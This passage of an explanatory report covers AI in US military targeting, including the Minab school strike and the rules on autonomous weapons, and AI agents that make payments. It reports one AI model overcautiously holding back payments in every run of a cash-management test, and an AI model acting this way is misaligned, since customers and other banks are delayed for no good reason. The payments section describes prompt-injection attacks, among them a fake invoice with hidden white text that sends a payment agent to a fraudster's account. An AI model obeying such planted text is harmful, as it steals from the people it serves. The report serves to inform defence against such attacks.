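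The reports disagree more about AI's role. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error in wartime. Albergotti's sources agreed, blaming the people who had built the target list. Klare reports a preliminary Central Command assessment that someone had added the school to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though he considers AI's role unclear.

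By September, the reported explanation had changed. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that a Pentagon investigation found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting had both contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, attributes similar findings to a Bloomberg report that cited officials involved in the unpublished review. Those officials blamed old imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI.

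The March and September accounts can both be right. People failed to update the record of the site, and software may then have moved that record towards a strike before anyone checked it. But outsiders cannot tell how much the software contributed, or even whether Maven ranked this target. More than 120 House Democrats asked on 12 March whether the military had used Maven to identify the school.

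Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The head of its British business told MyJoyOnline that militaries decide how to use AI in targeting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the use of AI in the strike had not crossed the company's "red lines" (News Times, *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, 2026). He also said that he did not know what role Claude had played, if any, and that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web.

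The Pentagon had not released its findings on the Iran school strike as of 26 November, according to O'Connor. In early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said only that the military was investigating and never targets civilians, the Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer. President Trump blamed Iran without evidence, Reuters (2026) reported, and later said he did not know enough about the strike. Investigators interviewed service members involved in it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

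If CNN's sources are right, the system displayed the right warning before the Minab strike and people overrode it. The strike would then be weak evidence that AI picks bad targets, and stronger evidence that approval steps can fail. The missile was launched at a school even though the process included lawyers, reviewers and an officer with authority to order the strike.

### What should commanders do with the time they save?

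Supporters point to serious failures of the older methods. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a US airstrike that hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, both of which happened despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. Software can take in more information than those staffs could, and it does not get tired. Cooper promises that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and says AI shortens tasks from hours or days to seconds.

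Most of their report is about less deadly work. One case study covers keeping artillery supplied with ammunition. Another covers the planning cycle for air operations, which takes 72 hours to match aircraft and crews to missions. They think AI could shorten that cycle considerably. They expect collecting the data to be harder than building the software, because much of the data is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep.

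In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, another CSIS report, Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that large headquarters are too slow and too vulnerable to Chinese attack. They want smaller staffs who verify the AI's recommendations and can take over if networks fail. The Pentagon's AI office helped pay for the report, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which has an interest in such changes.

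Supporters of targeting software can also cite Minab. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and Albergotti thinks a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike. Software could run that search for every target on a list of thousands. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools and so do not get them. That may be changing, since TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes a new focus on civilian protection at the company.

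Critics doubt that people can make real decisions at this pace. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that when people and machines work at different speeds, the technology may end up driving the decisions it should support. The paper nevertheless calls Minab a human error and insists that commanders and analysts must answer for it. Witnesses told Congress at a September hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London told MyJoyOnline that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves very little time to verify that a target is not civilian.

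Striking more targets a day would lead to more mistakes even if reviewers worked as carefully as before. Suppose one target record in 1,000 is dangerously out of date and nobody catches it. A force that strikes 100 targets a day would hit a wrong site about once every ten days, and one that strikes 1,000 would do so about once a day. To keep the number of mistakes from rising, better records or better checks would have to cut the error rate to one in 10,000.

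Much of the disagreement is therefore about how commanders use the time and staff that the software frees. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, a commander could strike many more targets, manage with a smaller staff, or assign some of the other 1,980 people to check targets. Public evidence from Iran suggests that much of the gain went into striking more targets. RUSI's researchers also think cuts to the Pentagon's work on preventing civilian harm probably made the failure at Minab worse, which would mean the military had fewer people checking targets just as the number of strikes rose.

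It is also unclear whether the extra volume achieved much. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. In July, Cooper reportedly told the White House that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran, but in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Maven can help a commander find the next target, but these targeting systems do not assess whether striking it would help end the war.

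### Other armed forces

NATO allies also use Maven, according to CSIS. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments at the tactical and strategic levels. They note that these systems differ substantially, but all of them gather and sort intelligence from many sources to support decisions, usually about targets. RUSI reports that Russia and Britain also use AI in targeting. These accounts are much less detailed than the public record on Maven, and they do not show how much any of these systems does after someone approves a strike.

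Some much older weapons have come closer to acting on their own than Maven has. In the 1980s the US military fielded the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, which used expert systems (programs that follow rules written by specialists). Once operators switched on automatic mode, both could fire at incoming missiles and aircraft without approval for each shot.

Those weapons might have only seconds to respond, while a fixed target on a list compiled over decades leaves much more time. The school at Minab had stood behind its own wall for roughly ten years, and nothing about the building required a quick decision.

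## Which rules govern AI that starts a military action?

The main American rule on weapons that choose their own targets is a Pentagon policy called Directive 3000.09. It allows such weapons under certain conditions and probably does not apply to targeting software such as Maven.

The US Department of Defense first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It is internal policy rather than law, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

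### What the directive requires

The directive requires that commanders and operators of weapons with autonomous functions be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary of more than a dozen terms does not define the phrase. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the setting, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

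The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. An operator-supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon that a person can interrupt.

| Category | Who selects the target | Can an operator stop an attack? | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A person | Not necessarily | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Yes, by design | Yes, except for certain defensive uses against equipment, such as incoming missiles |
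| Other autonomous | The weapon | Not necessarily | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

Suppose an operator marks three tanks on a screen and launches a drone at them. The drone is semi-autonomous because a person picked those tanks, even if it flies there by itself, tracks them and chooses when to strike. If the operator instead tells it to destroy any tank it finds in the valley, it is working as an autonomous weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but the glossary's definition of that term excludes general classes of target and even a particular model of tank.

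Just Security describes a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander approved, and whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

A weapon's category can also depend on how its owners use it. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. Like the payment agent, the drones could do more than their users allow. The directive partly addresses this by requiring senior review of a weapon designed with an autonomous mode, even if it also has a semi-autonomous one.

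In a senior review, three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces can use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for more input. They also examine the testing, a legal review, and the risk to people and objects that are not targets.

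An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This could matter a good deal for AI, because suppliers may replace a model several times a year and someone has to judge whether each new one is different enough to need a review.

In cases of urgent military need, any of these officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review. The requirement for human judgment still applies under a waiver, but the directive sets no expiry date for the waiver itself. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which catalogues AI legislation, lists a provision requiring the defence secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver, with the reason and the expected duration.

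### A common misreading

Many people, including some at the Pentagon, believe that Directive 3000.09 requires a human in the loop. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The directive contains no such requirement. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. It sets out how officials can approve such a weapon and exempts some defensive weapons from senior review. A supervised air-defence system has a human on the loop. Officials could also approve an offensive weapon that nobody can recall after launch, if they were satisfied that its design allowed enough human judgment.

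All of that judgment could come before the weapon is switched on. A commander might activate an anti-ship weapon for two hours over a stretch of sea where intelligence shows only enemy warships. The commander has set limits in advance on the place, the period and the kind of target, but no person has approved any particular ship.

Flexible wording has practical advantages. A rule that required approval for each shot would make defence against a large missile attack nearly impossible, and a rule written for today's drones could soon become outdated. Michael Horowitz, who led work on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that the department had drafted it to adapt to new technologies.

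But it is hard to show that anyone has broken a rule when its main term is undefined. Davidovic proposes that, at a minimum, human judgment must help explain why a weapon hit one target and not another, which would be a stricter test in some cases. The order to destroy any tank in the valley explains why the drone did not attack a truck, but does little to explain why it hit one tank and not another.

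It is less clear than official statements suggest whether the United States has fielded an offensive weapon of this kind. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the military does not currently authorise any, and finds no reports to the contrary, but notes that the department has never said so directly. The directive alone cannot settle the question because it provides a way to approve these weapons.

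### What the directive leaves out

The Department of Defense's rules exclude autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. For AI agents, these exclusions matter at least as much as what the rules cover.

An agent that breaks into an enemy's network and shuts down a power station would therefore fall outside the directive, even if people died as a result. An agent that sends an unarmed drone to look at a road would also fall outside it. Most decision-support software probably does too, because it produces lists, maps and recommendations and has no weapon of its own.

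The directive therefore probably covers targeting software only when it is part of a weapon. It counts finding possible targets, showing them to an operator and ranking selected targets as functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. If a drone's onboard computer flags a tank, the directive's testing requirements apply. If software at headquarters flags the same tank and a person then orders a missile strike, the requirements probably apply to the missile but not the software. A system that proposes a thousand targets in a day needs no review by the three officials, who might spend months examining a drone that attacks one vehicle at a time.

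Other rules still apply to the headquarters software. Commanders must follow the law of war, and the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI call for appropriate judgment, traceable methods and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they can use AI in the kill chain, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ.

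Newer systems make it harder to separate weapon systems from other software. Scale AI, a Pentagon supplier, uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI that plans, tests and carries out actions in several steps. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such systems belong in the Pentagon's categories. An agent that chooses a target and instructs a separate drone to attack it might count as part of a weapon system or as office software. It would be better to settle this before someone builds such an agent.

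### The order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which concerns AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It ordered the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September).

The memorandum calls for faster adoption, but also for reliable, controllable systems and rigorous testing throughout their use. These demands are hard to meet together because testing takes time. According to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, commanders and agency heads remain responsible at every level of command.

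In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. An adversary might even manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident to get an ally to close its bases to American forces. Gallego also asked what would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems, which a revision limited to weapons would not address.

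There are reasonable arguments for updating the policy. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated within six months, and that lawmakers had to consider what adversaries were building. Horowitz was not especially worried about a revision. He expected the military to want reliable weapons, since an unreliable drone endangers the troops who launch it.

The revision was still pending on 24 July, and no revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or changed the policy without publishing it. The 2023 version is therefore the best public guide to the rules, though nobody outside the department can be sure it is complete.

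On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would use many of these weapons and is meant to speed up the use of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November calls for an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The milestones Vincent lists cover a commander, careers in robotics and talks with Congress, but not a revised directive. The memo's signatories wrote that Hegseth can delegate the powers already available if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

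### The unpublished targeting doctrine

The directive governs weapons. Targeting doctrine guides how military staffs find, choose and process targets, so a change in doctrine could affect the software that the directive does not cover.

On 25 June 2026, Bloomberg reported, based on internal documents, that the Pentagon had approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April. The Pentagon has not published the text. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a French-language summary of the report, contrasts current procedures, in which a human operator starts each action, with future systems in which AI could start some steps under human supervision. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes the phrase that attracted attention, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

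In the terms used here, that would be a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The reported wording does not go as far as Wondrasek's conclusion that the sentence ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. "Actions" could include firing a missile, but also opening a file on a possible target, asking a satellite for another picture or sending an order to a unit for approval. Agent Network already scans for developments and presents options without being asked, and a commander still makes the final choice.

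The doctrine describes systems the Pentagon expects to have, which does not mean it has approved them. A weapon that selects its own targets would still need to meet the directive's requirements. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's current AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. A Joint Staff representative said the revision resulted from several years' work that drew on lessons from operations.

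The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) provides some official evidence that doctrine has changed. It describes a revision of the Air Force's targeting publication that incorporates updates from the joint publication, including 50 revised definitions. The Air Force also added requirements for reducing and responding to civilian harm. The joint publication is probably the one whose revision gave AI a larger role, and these changes suggest that the revision covered other matters too.

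Without the text, outsiders cannot tell which actions AI might start, how closely a person would have to watch, or how much time that person would get to object. A supervisor with ten minutes to cancel a request for satellite images has a very different job from one with ten seconds to cancel a strike.

### The defence bill

Congress could put firmer rules into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says the draft largely supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but adds requirements for human responsibility.

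The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds more specific conditions. Systems would have to allow human supervision, provide ways to intervene or stop an attack, and include a fail-safe that returns control to a person. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. After a disaster like the one at Minab, such records could help investigators learn how a site got onto the target list and who had a chance to remove it.

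The bill would also write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could not drop it in the next revision. A new repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Much of the testing would fall to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The committee's draft bans the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A president would have to make the launch decision personally, but AI could still help choose the targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. Much like the directive, the draft focuses on the final approval and leaves earlier steps open.

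Another provision could cover decision-support software. According to NOTUS, the bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", although it does not explain what that would involve. The ban would be broader than Directive 3000.09 in one respect, because it would cover planning as well as weapons.

These were committee proposals, and by mid-June the bill had not reached the Senate floor. They become law only if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

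### Can a supplier set the limits?

Anthropic tried to set limits on military AI by contract when it refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its partnership with the Pentagon dates from 2024 (Fortune, 2026). *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) describes how a quiet contract dispute in February became a confrontation over who decides the legal, ethical and safety limits of AI in war.

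Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons after review, so Anthropic's ban on them was stricter than the Pentagon's own policy. The Pentagon holds that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use, and it did not want a supplier to forbid something the law permits. Hegseth called Anthropic's chief executive an "ideological lunatic" over the company's demand, according to the CNN report on KTVZ.

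The court rulings described earlier have not settled the dispute. Anthropic has won an important ruling on retaliation, but one of the Pentagon's two supply-chain designations still stands.

Other suppliers accepted broader terms. OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons applies only where a law, regulation or departmental policy requires human control. The obvious policy to consult, Directive 3000.09, requires human judgment but does not require a person to control each attack. The clause may therefore add little to what the directive already prohibits. OpenAI's assurance that the contract refers to today's policies would matter more if a revised directive weakened the reviews.

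Google reached a similar arrangement, according to press reports summarised by Fudan University. The Pentagon may reportedly use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", with wording that they should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control. Much again depends on what "appropriate" means and who decides.

There is a decent argument for letting suppliers set some limits. They know how their models fail, and they can stop a use before a court or Congress has considered it. A company that thinks its model cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians has good reason to keep it out of weapons.

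The counterargument is that a company's managers answer to shareholders rather than to voters, as an elected government does. Military planners also cannot depend on a tool that its maker might withdraw during an operation. NSPM-11 addresses that concern by requiring agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or alter a system in use without federal approval, according to Carahsoft. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) adds that agency heads must end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with administration policy.

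A more basic weakness of supplier limits is that each contract binds only one supplier. Fudan University notes that using models from several companies at once reduces any single company's power to enforce its policies. The Pentagon's use of Grok for operations against Iran shows that it had alternatives. A law or directive would apply whichever model the military used.

Anthropic's terms also allowed much of the work of targeting. They banned fully autonomous weapons, but in Maven, Claude reportedly analysed intelligence and perhaps ranked targets for people to approve. Even if the Pentagon had accepted all the company's conditions, officers could have used Claude to help prepare the first day's strikes on Iran.

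### Rules outside the United States

Britain's Ministry of Defence uses similar language in its policy of November 2024, which calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. "Oversight" may suggest that someone keeps watching after a weapon is activated, whereas American commanders could exercise their judgment beforehand. But the difference in wording alone is weak evidence of how each force would use a weapon.

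Australia adopted a policy in March 2026 that sets no operational standard, according to an article in The Cove. The article offers draft procedures that individual units could use until formal doctrine replaces them. All three countries have duties under the law of armed conflict, so what is missing is mainly guidance on how an officer should apply that law when software proposes targets, including how many to check and what to do when there isn't time.

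International talks have moved slowly. Countries took up the issue of lethal autonomous weapons in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. They later set up an expert group, which was still discussing a draft text in 2025. The UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but Just Security reported in July that countries had not reached that goal, partly because they disagreed over definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban.

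A 2021 UN report described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against retreating forces without a data link between the drone and its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, while the manufacturer insists that a human operator carries out its strikes. Inspectors would struggle to tell who was right without the drone's internal records, and they would face the same difficulty under a treaty whenever a country denied breaking it.

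Fear of rivals also makes agreement harder. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia deployed an autonomous attack drone, the V2U, in February 2025. The drone can reportedly find, choose and strike a target without an operator. Governments that believe this may hesitate to give up similar weapons, but they also have a reason to want a ban that covers Russia.

The UN also held informal exchanges in June 2026 on military AI more broadly. Human Rights Watch's briefing for those talks, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), drew attention to AI's role in deciding whom to target, how much force to use and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. Software can influence all of these decisions without firing a weapon, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover most of them.

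## How do AI agents get authority to pay, transfer and trade?

An AI agent gets authority to move money when a person or company connects it to an account, card or digital wallet and sets limits on what it may do there. People have long let asset managers trade for them and brokers place their orders, and *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) treats AI agents as a new form of this kind of delegation. But payment systems are mostly designed for a person to give final approval, and the law is unclear about who bears the loss when software approves a transaction by mistake.

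### Advisers, co-pilots, trading programs and autonomous agents

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, separate four kinds of financial software:

- An advisory agent gives financial advice but cannot carry out a transaction.
- A co-pilot system needs a person to confirm each transaction.
- A programmatic trader acts without confirmation but follows fixed rules, such as selling a share when its price falls below $40.
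- An autonomous financial agent uses a language model and has lasting control of funds or payment credentials. It plans and makes transactions without approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as banks, exchanges and other agents.

The invoice agent described earlier was an advisory agent while it only commented on the payment queue. It became a co-pilot when it drafted payments for a clerk, and an autonomous financial agent when it could release them.

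For decades, programs have traded without a person approving each order, and they can do great damage. But the owner of a fixed-rule program can read its rules and work out what it will do at a given price. Nobody can predict a language model's actions that way, so its owner has to enforce limits in separate software.

The market also affects how easily an agent can start trading. On a stock exchange, a trader's orders pass through a broker's market-access controls, and someone has to open an account, pass identity checks and agree who is liable. In decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain do the work of brokers and banks, an agent with a digital wallet can trade straight away. Gong expects agents to develop there first for that reason, but does not suggest that decentralised finance is safer.

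### One purchase under a published protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure log-ins, is now developing AP2.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a user has allowed. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, which stops matching if anyone alters the text. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two types of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the payment what it may spend. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, while a closed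 one covers a specific basket at a specific price.

The documentation includes sample data for a pair of gold sneakers that costs $199. If the buyer is absent when the agent pays, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent drafts open mandates for one pair of these sneakers, from one named shop, for no more than $200. In the sample, they expire after an hour.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls, shows the conditions to the buyer. The buyer approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates. They also identify the agent's own key, so another agent cannot use them.
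3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of its contents and price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket and attaches the open ones.
5. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the buyer's card, checks the payment against the buyer's conditions. If it complies, the provider releases a token that can pay only for this purchase.
6. The shop checks the basket, its payment processor checks the payment, and each issues a signed receipt.

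If the buyer is present, the agent fills the basket first and the buyer approves the finished purchase.

| Document | Who signs if the buyer is present | Who signs if the buyer is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for a future purchase | Not needed | Buyer |
| Contents and price of the basket | Shop | Shop |
| Approval of this purchase and payment | Buyer | Agent |
| Receipts | Shop and payment processor | Shop and payment processor |

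A buyer who is present is in the loop for that purchase. An absent buyer relies on limits set in advance, which can also include a range of dates, a total budget and a maximum number of payments. The shop can ask the buyer to return and confirm an order, for instance if the request does not name a specific product.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to make all these checks, even at a shop that uses a language model to talk to customers. The protocol still depends on trust in a few places. In one arrangement, the company that provides the agent signs for the buyer, so the shop and the bank must trust that company to have obtained the buyer's consent. A budget also works only if someone keeps an accurate total of what the agent has spent.

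According to Mao and colleagues, AP2 was still a research proposal without a widely adopted implementation in early 2026. Of the schemes they reviewed, they considered the most mature to be the Machine Payments Protocol, which the payments company Stripe co-wrote. Visa and Mastercard also have products or projects that let agents pay through existing card networks.

### How a fraudster can give the agent instructions

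AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an agent treats as an instruction. They therefore treat every language model in the process as a potential attacker.

RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* gives a hypothetical example in which a very small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends the business a £940 invoice in the name of a regular supplier. In white text on the white background, the fraudster tells the agent that the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. The model receives both the owner's instructions and the invoice as text, and cannot reliably tell which sentences have the owner's authority. The agent pays the fraudster, although the owner has not clicked on anything or seen the invoice.

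The company's limits determine how much it can lose:

- A cap of £1,000 on each payment allows this theft and does nothing to stop a repeat. Thirty such invoices would cost £28,200.
- A total budget of £3,000 a week would stop the agent after three payments, or £2,820.
- A list of approved bank accounts that the agent cannot edit would block every payment, because the fraudster's account is not on it.
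- An approval step for changed bank details would also work if the clerk rings the supplier on a known number. It might fail if the clerk reads only the agent's summary.

Ordinary code has to enforce these limits. An instruction to the agent such as "never pay a new account" is just text the agent reads, and the fraudster can argue against it in text the agent also reads.

Limits are less useful when the agent chooses where to shop. Russell & Bromley, a British shoe brand, lost its website after it went into administration in January 2026, and fraudsters set up copies. RUSI cites findings from Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, that ChatGPT was recommending some of the fake sites to shoppers by June. An agent whose mandate named no particular shop could buy from a fake site, which could sign the basket like any other shop. The buyer would lose the price of the shoes, though no more than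 the mandate allowed.

### Payments that nobody can reverse

A bank can often reverse a mistaken card payment or freeze the account that received it, but a blockchain has no central institution that can do this. Many computers keep copies of the same ledger, and once they accept a transfer, nobody can erase it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that this makes agents' errors and crimes much harder to undo.

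An agent called Lobstar Wilde reportedly tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 in the cryptocurrency ether to an attacker who had injected a command. Exchanges can sometimes intervene when a thief converts stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Some issuers can also freeze their stablecoins, which are tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. A careful thief can avoid many of these controls.

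Cryptocurrency also has advantages for agents. Under the x402 protocol, a website can answer an agent's request for data with a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. The agent does not need an account with the seller or a person's approval for the charge, which suits small, frequent purchases that would be tedious to approve.

Marino and Juels recommend testing agents' blockchain abilities before release and adapting fraud-detection systems to watch for them. A simpler precaution is to keep little money in an agent's wallet, so that it can't send a large sum by mistake.

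### Did the customer authorise the payment?

Existing US law cannot hold an agent legally responsible, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). Any loss an agent causes must therefore fall on someone else, such as the customer, the bank, the merchant or the agent's developer.

British rules offer two ways to get a refund, and the £940 payment may not qualify for either. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, banks must promptly refund payments that the customer did not authorise. But customers can consent in advance instead of approving each payment. A bank could argue that the owner consented by telling the agent to settle invoices. The owner could reply that permission to pay a supplier does not cover payment to a stranger who tampered with the invoice. RUSI points out that the rules do not make clear what a customer consents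 to when setting up an agent.

The other route covers scams in which a fraudster tricks the customer into making the payment. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses for many of these. For the rules to apply, the fraudster must "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", but in the invoice example the fraudster manipulated software. It would be odd if owners could get a refund when they read the fake invoice themselves but not when an agent read it for them. Banks might reasonably answer that refunding these payments would mean insuring software they neither chose nor tested.

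A similar question about consent arises under EU law because Britain's 2017 regulations implemented the EU's second Payment Services Directive. Britain's reimbursement scheme came later and does not apply in the EU.

In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers from electronic transfers that someone else makes without authority. This protection generally does not cover transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave access, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. A bank could argue that connecting an agent to an account is the same as handing over a card. But an agent is not a person, and it is unclear whether a court would treat the company behind it as having been given access. A small business would have less protection, because Regulation E covers only consumers.

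Citi, PNC and Citizens now hold customers liable, under the banks' own terms, for what AI agents do with their accounts, according to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a post on a business blog. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, as *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports. In October the head of JPMorgan, Jamie Dimon, warned customers about "rogue agents" and urged them to understand the risk of a "liability transfer".

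Banks may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Signed mandates would help, because a bank could compare the payment with the shopper's conditions. If an agent paid $260 under a $200 mandate, whoever accepted the payment should have refused it. But if a fraudster tricks the agent into a bad purchase for $190, the mandate shows only that the payment was within the limit. AP2 provides evidence for such disputes but leaves others to decide who bears the loss.

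### Could an agent manage a bank's cash?

Banks also make large payments to one another, often through systems that settle each payment individually and immediately, such as Fedwire in the United States and CHAPS in Britain. A bank needs cash throughout the day, and it gets some from the central bank by pledging assets as collateral, which has a cost. Its cash managers therefore decide how much to obtain in the morning and which payments to hold back until money arrives from other banks.

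In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested whether a general-purpose model could make these decisions. They used OpenAI's o3 model without special training, gave it short written scenarios, and ran each of the three main ones ten times.

| Situation | Usual choice | Runs with that choice |
|---|---|---|
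| The bank has $10. Two $1 payments are waiting, and an urgent $10 payment may come next. | Hold both payments | 10 of 10 |
| The bank has $10. Payments of $1 and $2 are waiting. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next. | Send $1 and hold $2 | 9 of 10 |
| The bank must decide how much cash to obtain at a cost of 1.5%. It owes $5 now and has a 90% chance of an urgent $10 payment next. In each period it has a 99% chance of receiving $5. | Obtain $5 | 8 of 10 |

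The choices were sensible, though according to the paper the second was not fully optimal. Sending the $2 payment would probably have been better. If the expected $2 arrived, the bank would still have $10 for the urgent payment, and if it didn't, the bank would fall short whichever payment it had sent.

In the third scenario, $5 is the right answer, but the model's reasoning contains a mistake. Obtaining $5 costs 7.5 cents and $10 costs 15 cents, while starting with nothing would cost more than 11 cents on average in delays and borrowing. The model calculated a 0.045% chance of having to borrow later because it counted only the case in which both incoming payments failed. The bank would also have to borrow if the urgent payment came and just one incoming payment failed, which brings the chance to about 1.8%, or 40 times as high. With different costs, the same mistake could have led to the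 wrong choice.

The model was also extremely cautious. In the first scenario, it held back both small payments in all ten runs even when the chance of an urgent payment was only 0.5%. This was not strictly wrong, because the prompt gave no penalty for delay, but a real bank that held up payments over a 1-in-200 risk would inconvenience its customers and other banks.

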